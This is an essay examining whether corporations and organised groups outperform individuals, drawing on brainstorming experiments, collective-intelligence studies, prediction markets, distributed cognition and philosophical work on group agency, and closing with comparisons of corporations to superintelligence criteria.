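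In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block compared brainstorming groups of four with nominal groups, in which four people worked separately and the researchers pooled their ideas. After duplicates were removed, the nominal groups had nearly twice as many ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that made the same comparison between equal numbers of people. Nominal groups outperformed real groups in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

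Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Real groups of four produced an average of 28 different ideas, and nominal groups produced about 75. The average quality was similar, so the nominal groups also produced more good ideas, about 9.5 compared with 2.5 for the real groups.

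People in groups may leave the work to others or keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but neither explanation fully accounts for the gap. Telling the boys that the researchers would assess each of them personally raised their output but left most of the gap. In an experiment with 36 students who all worked alone, those who expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them produced far fewer ideas. But when Diehl and Stroebe exposed both real and nominal groups to the same threat of evaluation, using 64 students, the nominal groups still produced many more ideas.

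The remaining possible explanation was that only one person in a group can talk at a time. In the last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put some of their 60 students in separate rooms and gave them lights that showed when somebody else was speaking. Some of these students had to wait until the lights were off before they spoke, while others could ignore the lights.

| Condition (four people each) | Average number of different ideas |
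|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but no need to wait | 103 |
| Working alone in the ordinary way | 106 |

Having to take turns cut the output of ideas roughly in half, even when people couldn't hear anybody else's ideas and nobody in the group could judge theirs. The students weren't short of time to speak, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that the limits of short-term memory explain the drop, because a person can hold only a few unspoken ideas in mind and can't develop new ones while waiting to say them.

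Later work has confirmed the basic result. Miller (2009) found that nominal groups did considerably better in a study of 105 student groups in 12 classes. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014) reviews three decades of research and identifies turn-taking as the major cause of the productivity loss. Researchers who pooled earlier experiments in a meta-analysis found that groups lost quality as well as quantity, and that larger groups lost more. They gave more weight than Diehl and Stroebe to social causes such as the presence of an observer, and the two sides disagreed about whether pooled results could settle the question.

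Brainstorming groups look better when compared with a single person. The four people in a room produced 56 ideas, which is probably about twice as many as a typical member would have produced alone and about half as many as all four would have produced working separately.

The waste also matters less to a company that wants only the best idea. Under Miles's assumptions about the quality of ideas, the best of 75 independent ideas should score about 148 on average, and the best of 28 about 140. The nominal groups' extra 47 ideas would add only eight points. They would help more if the company wanted ten good ideas.

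Corporations can avoid much of the loss by having people write instead of talk. *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* reports that when people type their ideas into a shared computer system, small groups do no better than the same number of people working separately, and may do worse, but large groups do clearly better. A large group presumably has more ideas worth building on, and nobody has to wait to type. In an hour-long meeting, ten people would get an average of six minutes each to speak. Google's written code reviews also let people contribute without waiting their turn.

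### A general intelligence of groups

Each of these experiments tests groups on one kind of task, but a claim about general intelligence has to cover many kinds. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and from these correlations psychologists extract a single general factor that typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in individuals' scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

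In one study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources, planned a shopping trip and typed text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and one factor accounted for 43% of the variation. That factor also predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. In another study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the factor accounted for 44% of the variation.

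Across the two studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Groups with more women scored higher, largely because the women were better at reading emotions.

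The figure of 43% is less impressive than it sounds. The average correlation between tasks in the first study was 0.28. If five tasks all have that correlation with one another, their main factor will account for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42%, of the variation. With five tasks, the figure cannot fall below 20%, even if the tasks have nothing in common. Woolley and colleagues also used a stricter method of extracting the factor, which gave 35% for all ten tasks in the larger study and 31% for the original tasks in the smaller one.

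More seriously, other researchers have had trouble finding the factor at all. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples containing 1,359 groups. Woolley and her associates reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. Across the available studies, the factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it explained about 7% of the variation between groups on those tasks.

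Rowe and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of six samples by Credé and Howardson, who concluded that the data did not support a general factor across a wide range of group tasks. Bates and Gupta raised a different objection. According to *High-performing teams*, they found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group intelligence. If so, groups would have a general factor simply because their members do. But Rowe and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between members' average IQ and group performance in the studies that measured both, which casts doubt on this explanation too.

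Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust factor that predicted performance on new tasks, and concluded that the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't remove the doubts about independent replication. It seems reasonable to think that some groups are better than others at a fairly wide range of tasks, but that the factor is not yet as well established as general intelligence in individuals.

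Even a perfectly reliable factor would only rank groups against each other. Psychologists calculate it from correlations, which would be the same if every group had scored 30 points lower on every task. They can find a general factor among ten-year-olds without supposing that ten-year-olds are cleverer than adults. A group with a high score has done well compared with other groups, but it might still be worse than a typical person at some of the tasks.

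Woolley and colleagues had 63 people work alone on an architectural design problem that groups in the larger study also attempted. They did this to check that individual intelligence predicted success at the task when people worked alone. Comparing the individuals' scores with the groups' scores would have applied the typical-person baseline, but only for one task.

### Kasparov against the World

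The most famous test of a crowd against the best-person baseline was a chess game played over the internet in 1999. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people.

The World Team had about a day for each move. Four young players, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, recommended moves and explained why. Other members discussed the position on an online bulletin board. Everyone could vote, and the team played the move with the most votes.

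A few strong analysts did most of the useful thinking. Krush, who was 15, suggested a surprising tenth move that gave the team a good position. She worked with other strong players and drew on the bulletin board discussion, and the voters followed her advice for about forty moves. The crowd therefore contributed mainly by recognising whose analysis deserved trust. Near the end, her recommendation for one important move did not appear in time, and the voters chose a losing move. Kasparov won on move 62, after four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

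The World Team almost certainly played better than a typical member could have alone, and probably better than Krush would have in an ordinary tournament game. But one game can't show how close the team came to Kasparov's strength. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24%, which means losing 76% of games if we ignore draws, compared with 50% for an equal. So a single loss is only about one and a half times as likely for a team 200 points weaker than Kasparov as for one equal to him.

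The conditions were also unusual. Kasparov played White and could read the team's public discussions, while the team had a day to study each position and could use chess programs. A company playing the same game would presumably have kept its analysis private and let Krush's group choose the moves. That might have avoided the mistake near the end, but it would also have made the game more a test of a few people than of 50,000.

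### Tests inside companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines prediction markets run inside Google, Ford and a large materials company identified only as Firm X. In these markets, employees buy and sell shares that pay out if something happens, such as a product launching on time. If a share that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance of the event. An employee who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

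These markets forecast better than the companies' own experts at all three firms, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. A 25% reduction makes a typical error about 13% smaller, so a sales forecast that would have been off by 10,000 cars would be off by about 8,700. The markets had biases, notably too much optimism at Google, but these generally shrank over time, and more experienced traders tended to bet against them.

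The experts are a stronger comparison than typical employees would be, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz did not compare the markets with the best forecaster anywhere, or with the average of the same number of private guesses. Traders could also use the experts' views when they had access to them. So the study shows that a company can improve on its usual forecasts by combining what its employees know, but not that the market is the best way to combine that knowledge, or that the market reasons better than the most capable person would with the same information.

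*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that randomly assigned 776 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI system. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Participants spent a day developing ideas for the company's real business needs, and expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them.

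Without AI, pairs scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals. This compares a pair with a typical person, so the pair has twice as much labour. The result might well reverse on the equal-numbers baseline, because by the best-idea formula the better of two separate proposals should on average score about 0.56 standard deviations above the individual mean. The company could therefore have done better by having two people work separately, provided it could tell which proposal was better. Under the formula for imperfect judges, ratings that correlated at about 0.43 with the official scores would be enough to match the pairs. A joint proposal may still have advantages that the scores don't measure, such as two departments' willingness to carry it out.

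Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations above individuals without it and did at least as well as pairs without AI. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 above individuals without it, hardly more than individuals with AI, although they were more likely to produce proposals in the top tenth. The AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have. Without it, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it both groups produced more balanced proposals. These were 2024 systems, and much more capable ones are now available, so the value of a second person may have changed.

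### The gap in scale

No researcher has given a whole corporation and an individual the same test. Most of the groups in these experiments had two to five members. Far more employees took part in the prediction markets, but they only made forecasts. The World Team was huge but had no managers or permanent staff. The experiment at Procter & Gamble, which employs more than 100,000 people, compared individuals with pairs.

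Extrapolating from these small groups to large companies would be risky. A group of four has little need for the hierarchy and modules that large companies use. It also has no archive of earlier work, no tests written by earlier members, and no time to train specialists. Laughlin and colleagues found no gain from adding a fourth or fifth person to a group solving a puzzle, but we can infer little from this about adding a thousandth engineer to an aircraft project, where there is far more work to divide. We also can't infer how well 25,000 programmers can work together in writing from the losses that occur when people take turns to speak.

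A direct test would need a task that one person could finish but that a company could still benefit from dividing, perhaps designing a light aircraft. Researchers could give the same specification and deadline to a manufacturer, to one of its typical engineers, to the best designer they could find, and to as many engineers working separately as the manufacturer assigned to the project. They could then build the designs and see which flew best. They would need many such contests, on different kinds of task, to conclude anything about general intelligence.

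## Does it matter that every part is only human?

The component objection assumes that no system is more intelligent than its most intelligent component. The human brain is a counterexample, because it can add two numbers and follow a sentence, although none of its roughly 86 billion neurons can do either.

Some properties pass from parts to wholes. A wall of clay bricks is made of clay, but it isn't necessarily light enough to lift with one hand just because each brick is. The objector therefore needs a reason to think that a limit on the intelligence of each part also limits the whole. Condorcet's theorem shows that accuracy, at least, isn't limited this way, because a majority of voters can be more reliable than any one of them.

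None of this shows that any company is intelligent. A group can also do worse than its members would have done separately, as happened in the brainstorming experiments. So we can infer very little about how well a company thinks just from knowing that every employee is human.

### Employees already think

The comparison with neurons has a weakness that allows a better version of the objection. Kuipers compares the people in a corporation to the cells and organs of a body, and Apple's decision to fire Steve Jobs to the way competing signals in the brain excite or inhibit a neuron until one side wins. But unlike neurons, Apple's managers had opinions about Jobs and could have explained them. Kuipers partly accepts this point. His lecture slides describe a corporation's intelligence as "only partly" distinct from that of its people, because human thinking carries out the corporation's problem-solving.

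The stronger objection is:

1. A corporation's employees already do its thinking.
2. Their thinking and the way they coordinate it fully explain the corporation's success.
3. Therefore the corporation has no intelligence beyond theirs.

This version doesn't imply that brains are unintelligent, because neurons don't think. But its conclusion could mean either that the corporation has no mind beyond its employees' minds or that it performs no better than they do. The premises somewhat support the claim about minds but don't support the claim about performance.

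For example, a good men's relay team carries a baton 400 metres in under 38 seconds, several seconds faster than anyone has run the distance alone. The four runners and three handovers fully explain this time, but it is still faster than any one person's. The team's top speed, however, is no higher than that of its fastest member. Whether the team is "faster than any human" therefore depends on whether we measure time over 400 metres or top speed.

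Legg and Hutter define intelligence by what an agent achieves, so on their definition a company is no less intelligent because we can fully explain its success. The objector would have to name tasks on which coordination adds nothing to the best employee's ability. Kuipers suggests one such task, imagining something that doesn't yet exist. He thinks corporations as such lack this ability and that Apple relied on Jobs for it. If he is right, a company can be only as imaginative as the most imaginative person whose ideas it accepts.

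The word "coordinate" in premise 2 also covers many things. In the imaginary firm of tax preparers, coordination might mean a shared office and a telephone. At Google it includes tests, rules about ownership and review, and programs that find and undo mistakes. Many of these reflect the thinking of people who have since left. If they account for much of the company's success, the objector concedes a lot by including coordination in the premise.

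### Thinking spread across a crew

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Hutchins (1995) argues that some thinking belongs to a whole group and its equipment. He studied how navigation teams on US Navy ships track the ship's position, which they must do every few minutes near land. Sailors on each side of the bridge sight landmarks and report their bearings by telephone. Another sailor logs the bearings, and a plotter finds the ship's position by drawing each bearing on the chart as a line through its landmark and seeing where the lines cross.

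In a ship's crew, the sailor who reports a bearing of 237 degrees doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter works out the position without having looked at the landmark. Hutchins therefore treats the crew and its instruments as a single computational system, which turns the sight of a lighthouse into a number, then a written entry, then a pencil line. He argues that groups must have some cognitive properties that we can't predict from the properties of their members.

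He gives much of the credit to the instruments. A person can do very different things with a tool than without it, partly because the tool's makers did some of the work beforehand. A plotter can find the ship's position with a ruler because surveyors and chart makers have already done the difficult geometry. Google's old tests similarly preserve what the people who wrote them knew about the code.

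Hutchins also describes what happened when the ship's main compass failed and the crew had to correct every bearing by hand. After a confused start, the sailors settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. In his account, nobody designed this arrangement, and the crew was using it before any member could have described it. This is harder for the objector to explain than the ordinary routine, because the group seems to have learned something that none of its members had worked out. Still, each sailor was adjusting to what the others did, so individual thinking plus coordination might explain this case too.

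One navigator can do all these jobs alone in open water, where there is more time, so the study doesn't show that the crew exceeded human intelligence. Hutchins also warns that groups don't always do better than individuals. When he simulated communities of simple neural networks, more communication didn't always improve their performance, which fits the earlier point about voters whose errors are correlated.

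Google's codebase works much like the ship's bridge. Nobody at Google works out alone whether a change is safe, since the author, the reviewer, the directory's owner and the tests each settle part of the question. The lawsuit fits the comparison less well. Reviewers can pass documents along much as sailors pass bearings, but the lead lawyer has to understand the argument well enough to defend it in court.

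### Results that nobody can vouch for alone

Ship navigation is simple enough for one person to check, but much scientific work isn't. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors on an experiment with short-lived particles called charmed particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. The team then examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 promising events to find 47 that involved charmed particles.

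One group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the analysis took about 180 person-years and the whole experiment about 280, or seven 40-year careers. William Bugg, one of the physicists, expected a better technique to overtake the result within three years, so even someone who lived long enough to do the experiment alone would have finished long after the result stopped mattering.

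Skill was an obstacle as well as time. The authors were all experimentalists, and Hardwig reports that none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. An exceptional person might conceivably learn all three jobs, but many people could not, however long they had. Hardwig himself struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never master the evidence for relativity.

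Many of the authors would not even have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig sets out the general pattern with five people, A to E. A and B each know something directly, while C, D and E rely at least partly on what others know. It fits a lawsuit well. Suppose a company sues a supplier over a broken machine:

- A, a metallurgist, knows that a bolt contained the wrong alloy.
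- B, a legal researcher, knows that the supplier is liable if its part caused the damage.
- C, an engineer, takes the metallurgist's word about the alloy and works out that the bolt caused the damage.
- D, the lead lawyer, takes the word of the engineer and the researcher and concludes that the supplier is liable.
- E, the chief executive, takes the lawyer's word for it.

The lawyer can't assess the metallurgy, and the metallurgist hasn't read the law, so who knows that the supplier is liable? Hardwig thinks we can say either that the lawyer and the executive know it "vicariously", without having all the evidence or perhaps even understanding it, or that the five of them know it together although none of them knows it individually. He suggests the second answer may be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

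Hardwig's argument is strong evidence that organised groups can establish things no member could establish alone. It is weaker evidence for a group mind, because we could instead say that individual members know these things vicariously, by relying on evidence that others hold. Each step of reasoning in the lawsuit also takes place in one person's head. The engineer infers the cause of the damage and the lawyer infers the liability. The company brings their conclusions together, and one bad inference could make the final answer wrong.

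### Three judges and a contract

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of a group agent, meaning an organised group that can hold beliefs and goals of its own and act on them. Part of their case is that a group's judgements can come apart from those of its members. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, illustrates this with a court of three judges. The law requires them to find the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. They judge as follows:

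| | Was there a contract? | Was it broken? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority thinks there was a contract, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks the defendant is not liable. If the court votes only on the verdict, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If it votes separately on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, then applies the law to the results, the defendant loses. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox and point out that in such cases the choice of voting method decides the outcome.

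The conflict arises because only Judge C belongs to both majorities. If a share *a* of the group accepts one premise and a share *b* accepts the other, at least *a* + *b* − 1 must accept both. When two thirds accept each premise, only one third is certain to accept both. A majority for the conclusion is certain only if *a* + *b* is more than 1.5, for example when more than 75% of the group accepts each premise. With ten equally supported premises, each would need the support of more than 95%. A company that must settle many connected questions can therefore easily contradict itself if it votes on each one separately.

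Pettit's other example is a company whose employees own it. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and everyone could bear the loss. One employee doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the protection would work and a third can't bear the loss, but each thinks the other two conditions are met. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the company decides by the votes on the conditions, it will reach a conclusion that none of its members holds.

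Groups also run into this problem over time. A board may make a series of decisions, each for good reasons, and then find that together they commit it to something most members would now reject. It can contradict its earlier decisions, accept the unwelcome result, or revise one of them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can always avoid this problem if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Pettit argues that many groups respond by putting consistency ahead of the majority's opinion, and he thinks such groups deserve to count as subjects in their own right.

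A court whose opinion differs from its judges' opinions is not necessarily more accurate than they are, but its voting method can affect its accuracy. Suppose the defendant is liable, and each of three judges independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise. One judge will get both premises right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the court votes on each premise separately, the majority will be right about 78% of the time on each, and about 61% of the time on both. If the judges vote only on the verdict, they will find the defendant liable about 48% of the time, which is no better than one judge.

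The advantage is smaller if one of the premises is false. A single judge will then correctly clear the defendant 79% of the time, a court voting on the premises 83%, and a court voting on the verdict 89%. So organisation can make the group more reliable than its members, but the best method depends on which mistake matters more. A company preparing a lawsuit faces a similar choice between asking its specialists about separate issues and asking them all whether it will win.

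Such examples may not reveal a group mind, because judges can vote strategically. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge A wants to clear the defendant. If she pretends to think there was no contract, that premise fails by two votes to one and the defendant wins. Someone who explained the verdict by what "the court" believed would miss her strategy. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the dilemma empirically and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is useful for designing institutions but doesn't establish that group minds exist.

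### Can individual people explain everything?

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that groups do things but denies that they are agents in their own right. In *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), he analyses "we built a boat" as meaning that each of us contributed, as an agent, to one event, the building of the boat. His 2017 book *From Plural to Institutional Agency* extends the analysis to organisations by adding roles. When a company sues, a lawyer signs and files a document. Her act counts as the company's because people accept rules that give someone in her position the power to act for it.

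On this analysis, "Google maintains two billion lines of code" means roughly that thousands of people in recognised roles each help to keep the code working. IBM's defence against the government consisted of what its lawyers, witnesses and managers did in their roles. Ludwig can accept that no individual could have done either job and still deny that the company is an agent in addition to its members. Similarly, a string quartet can play music that no violinist could play alone, but the quartet is not a fifth musician.

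In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert asks what group mental states would explain. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires a programmer named Sally. Committee members judged her suitable, somebody in human resources sent the letter, and somebody else arranged her pay. Rupert argues that what these people thought and did fully explains why Sally has a job, so adding an intention of Microsoft's own would explain nothing further. Unless we have some independent reason to believe in group mental states, he argues, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.

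We can still truthfully say that Microsoft intends to build an operating system. Rupert compares this to saying that the average American family has 3.14 members, which may be true even though no family has 0.14 of a person. Both statements are convenient summaries of facts about individuals.

Rupert argues that the same reasoning doesn't abolish individual minds, even though neurons could in principle explain everything Sally does. His first reason is that each of us has direct evidence of having thoughts, whereas we have no such evidence for a company's. His second is that abolishing individual minds would remove the whole subject of psychology, which describes patterns that neuroscience can't easily capture because very different physical arrangements could produce the same thought. Abolishing a company's supposed thoughts would only remove a duplicate, since they belong to the same science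 as its employees' thoughts and are redundant if the employees' thoughts explain everything.

He applies the same test to animals that share out food efficiently. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, about 80% of the animals will go to the first. A single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site. A hundred such birds will therefore distribute themselves correctly without any group thought, even though the flock appears to have solved a problem.

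Rupert's account seems convincing for much of the lawsuit. In Galanter's example, a few lawyers could have devised the carmakers' strategy of choosing which dealers to fight, so explaining it doesn't require a thought that belongs to the manufacturer alone. The codebase fits his account less well. When a program at Google automatically undoes a faulty change, no employee has decided anything about that change. Rupert could reply that engineers decided in advance what the program should do. But he also argues that a typical group acts only through the bodies of its members, and he allows that an automated factory might be an exception. Google's software looks like a similar exception, since automated systems already made most of the daily changes to the codebase in 2015.

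The individual explanation also may not always be simpler. One could explain why IBM kept fighting from 1969 to 1982 by listing what each of its lawyers and executives believed. It would be much shorter to say that IBM expected to do better by fighting than by settling, and this could remain true while the people in charge changed. Rupert would presumably regard the short version as a summary of the long one. He grants that future evidence could show that group states explain some things, and in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019) he treats the minds of courts, corporations and labour unions as a question for the philosophy of science.

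Ludwig and Rupert therefore give good reasons to be cautious about attributing minds to groups, but neither gives a reason to think that companies perform only at human level. Their arguments would matter more if a superintelligence had to be an intellect, as Bostrom required in 1998, and not just achieve what an intellect would.

### Do the tools count?

Rupert describes what people pass around at work, such as letters and policy documents, as noncognitive physical things. Andy Clark and David Chalmers take a more generous view of such objects in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, who wants to go there too, remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she already had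 a belief about the address before she recalled it, he had one before he looked it up.

"The Extended Mind" doesn't count every book a person might consult as part of that person's mind. Otto always carries his notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads. Some of a company's tools would meet similar conditions. Google's engineers, for example, routinely run the tests and act on the results. An unindexed archive of old case files would not qualify.

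Under Rupert's stricter standard, a state is cognitive only if it belongs to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. A tree doesn't think just because someone has clever thoughts about it, and neither does a document that a lawyer reads once. Google's tests and review system are much more lasting and integrated, but Rupert would still ask whether the engineers' minds already explain the results. He considers it an open question whether any group has such a set of mechanisms.

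Whether every part of a company is only human depends on whether its tools count as parts of the thinking system. If they do, then not every part works at human level, since some tools search and calculate far faster than people, but the comparison must then let the individual use tools too. If they don't, the objector can discount whatever the company achieves through them.

Suppose one engineer had Google's entire repository to herself, with all its tests and machines. In 2015 Google's developers averaged 0.64 changes each per working day. At that rate she would make about three a week, while the company's developers together made 80,000. She could probably make a typical change nearly as well as she could at Google, though she would have no reviewer and no specialists to ask. Most of the company's remaining lead would be in the number of changes it could make.

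However, this comparison gives her tests and programs that thousands of people wrote, which are part of what the company achieved. It might be fairer to give her only the tools that an outsider could buy. That would severely handicap her work on the codebase, because the most useful tests and records are private. It would matter less in the lawsuit, where precedents are public and anyone can buy software to search them. As the Bun project showed, individuals' tools are improving quickly, so the gap between a company and a well-equipped person may shrink.

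### Intelligence without consciousness

Some people resist the idea of an intelligent corporation because they can't believe that a corporation has feelings. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) supports their doubt with a well-known thought experiment in which the population of China controls an artificial body by radio. Each person follows a simple rule, such as pressing a button when a certain light comes on. Together their signals form the same pattern as those in a human brain, so for an hour the body behaves exactly as a human being would. Block doubts that this system would have any mental states, especially feelings. He uses the example to argue against functionalism, the view that having a mind depends only on how a system's states relate to one another and to its inputs and outputs.

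Eric Schwitzgebel draws a very different conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists, who hold that conscious beings are made entirely of matter, generally accept that rabbits are conscious and that aliens with very different bodies could be. Schwitzgebel imagines some aliens whose brains are spread over detached limbs and others with colonies of insects in their heads instead of neurons. If these creatures behaved intelligently, he argues, a materialist should accept that they were conscious. But the United States is also a physical system that processes a huge amount of information, monitors itself and responds to its surroundings. Apart from a prejudice in favour of compact bodies, it is hard to find a reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the country.

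Both arguments could apply to a large corporation, though its employees have much more varied and demanding jobs than the people in Block's example. But Block and Schwitzgebel are asking whether a group can be conscious, not whether it can outperform a person. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any human, but hardly anybody infers that it is conscious. Kuipers considers corporations intelligent agents but thinks they are probably not conscious. Conversely, rabbits are presumably conscious but can't write software or argue a case, and if Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, it might still be worse than an ordinary citizen at many tasks.

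## How corporations score against criteria for superhuman intelligence

Several writers have judged corporations against some standard of intelligence. They largely agree about what companies can do but reach different conclusions, mainly because they apply different tests.

Kuipers applies one of the easiest criteria. To count as an intelligent agent, a corporation must have goals, knowledge and the ability to reason. Some of its knowledge is in databases and reports, but he thinks most of it is in the minds and skills of the staff. The company reasons partly by following set procedures. At other times one person makes a decision, and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts. Any competent adult also meets this criterion, so meeting it doesn't show that a corporation is more intelligent than a human, and Kuipers doesn't claim that it does. He thinks individuals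 are far better than corporations at innovative design, and that "design by committee" deserves its bad name.

This seems to clash with Arbital's judgement about Boeing's airliners. They disagree partly because Kuipers credits Steve Jobs, rather than the company, with the vision behind Apple's products. If a corporation includes its people, as it does here, Apple had all of Jobs's imagination for as long as it employed him and listened to him. The design work is also different. An airliner needs an enormous amount of detailed engineering, which a large staff can share, whereas Jobs's gift was for picturing what a product should be like.

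Kuipers is more impressed by the power of corporations. He notes that a company like Exxon negotiates with sovereign states as an equal, and that a corporation's wealth can keep compounding because it has no fixed lifespan. A million dollars growing at 5% a year becomes about $7 million over a 40-year career, but about $1.5 billion over 150 years. A fortune can grow this way without its owner making any clever decisions, so wealth and power are poor evidence of intelligence.

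### Which skills should count?

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further than Kuipers and concludes that many organisations already have "supra-human intelligence". It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. Its main evidence is that economists can model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very good at getting what they prefer.

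The post also responds to earlier remarks by Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk. Muehlhauser reserved the term "super-human intelligence" for an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, including composing music and manipulating other people. He accepted that some organisations beat the median human at certain things, such as digging oil wells, but thought an organisation that beat even the median human at everything would be very odd. The post replies that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. An oil company doesn't need to write symphonies, so its inability to do so isn't evidence about its intelligence.

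That rule is too generous. A chess program whose only goal is to win at chess would qualify as superhumanly intelligent, although it can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this by requiring success in a wide range of environments.

Muehlhauser's standard is too strict for this question, though it may suit superintelligence. If skills were uncorrelated, a person would have about one chance in a million of being in the top half of the population for all of twenty skills. Skills are in fact correlated, so the odds are better, but hardly anybody beats the median at everything. A corporation could therefore fail Muehlhauser's test and still outdo every individual.

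He was also describing what organisations usually do, and a large company could do much more if it had a reason to. With a year's notice and a generous budget, it could hire a composer, a novelist and a mathematician, and do about as well in each field as the best person willing to take the job, a range no individual has. This may only show what the company can buy, but it would be hard to make the comparison fairer by letting the individual hire experts too, because she would then be running a company.

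Muehlhauser's example of AI research is now out of date. He listed it among the things that organisations are not usually best at, which the post disputed at the time. Companies now build AI systems far more capable than any individual has built.

Miles, whose model of idea selection came up earlier, says corporations are "kind of" superintelligent. He says SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer, but being superhuman in one domain isn't enough, since a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic. He considers corporations generally intelligent because their people are, and judges them somewhat superhuman in some ways and somewhat below human level in others. Scheyer similarly concluded in a literature review that corporations are general intelligences but not superintelligences. The review provided one of the topics for the Foresight Institute's *Seminar on Artificial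 General Intelligences & Corporations*.

### Arbital's criteria

Arbital assesses corporations against a list of abilities that might make an AI advanced enough for its goals to become a safety problem.

| Criterion | Verdict on corporations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work that many people can share | Strongly superhuman | Boeing can put a whole staff of engineers on one airliner |
| Work that is hard to share | Between below-human and high-human | A company plays Go about as well as its best player |
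| Speed | No basic advantage over a person | Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster |
| Improving its own intelligence | Little interest and little success | A company can't redesign its employees' brains |
| Forecasts that no human can improve on | Fails, except perhaps in a few areas | Very few companies run large, well-funded prediction markets |
| Plans that no human can improve on | Fails | Nobody knows how to pool people's strategic judgement reliably |

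Corporations score as superhuman only on shared work. They fall short on the other criteria largely because human brains do nearly all of their thinking and have to communicate in words. Hiring lets a company do more things at once, but it doesn't make any of those brains larger, faster or better designed. A chief executive with ten thousand staff has far more help than a shopkeeper, but she still has to understand a proposed merger with one ordinary brain. Arbital contrasts companies with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could run faster, rewrite its own algorithms, and grow as a single mind with quick internal connections, whereas a company would have to hire more people and explain the problem to them.

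Arbital judges that high-level corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. It claims that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem to be worse than their own chief executives. A company can choose worse strategies than the person running it would because the people inside it don't all have the same goals. For example, an executive may reject a profitable plan for fear of being personally liable if it goes wrong.

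Another LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly artificial intelligence"), suggests a different cause. It describes corporations as AIs made of people, but "not very good AI architectures", because they pass information down a hierarchy well and up it poorly. For example, an engineer may know in March that a product won't be ready by June while the board is still planning a June launch. The company can then act foolishly even though everyone involved may be acting sensibly on what they know.

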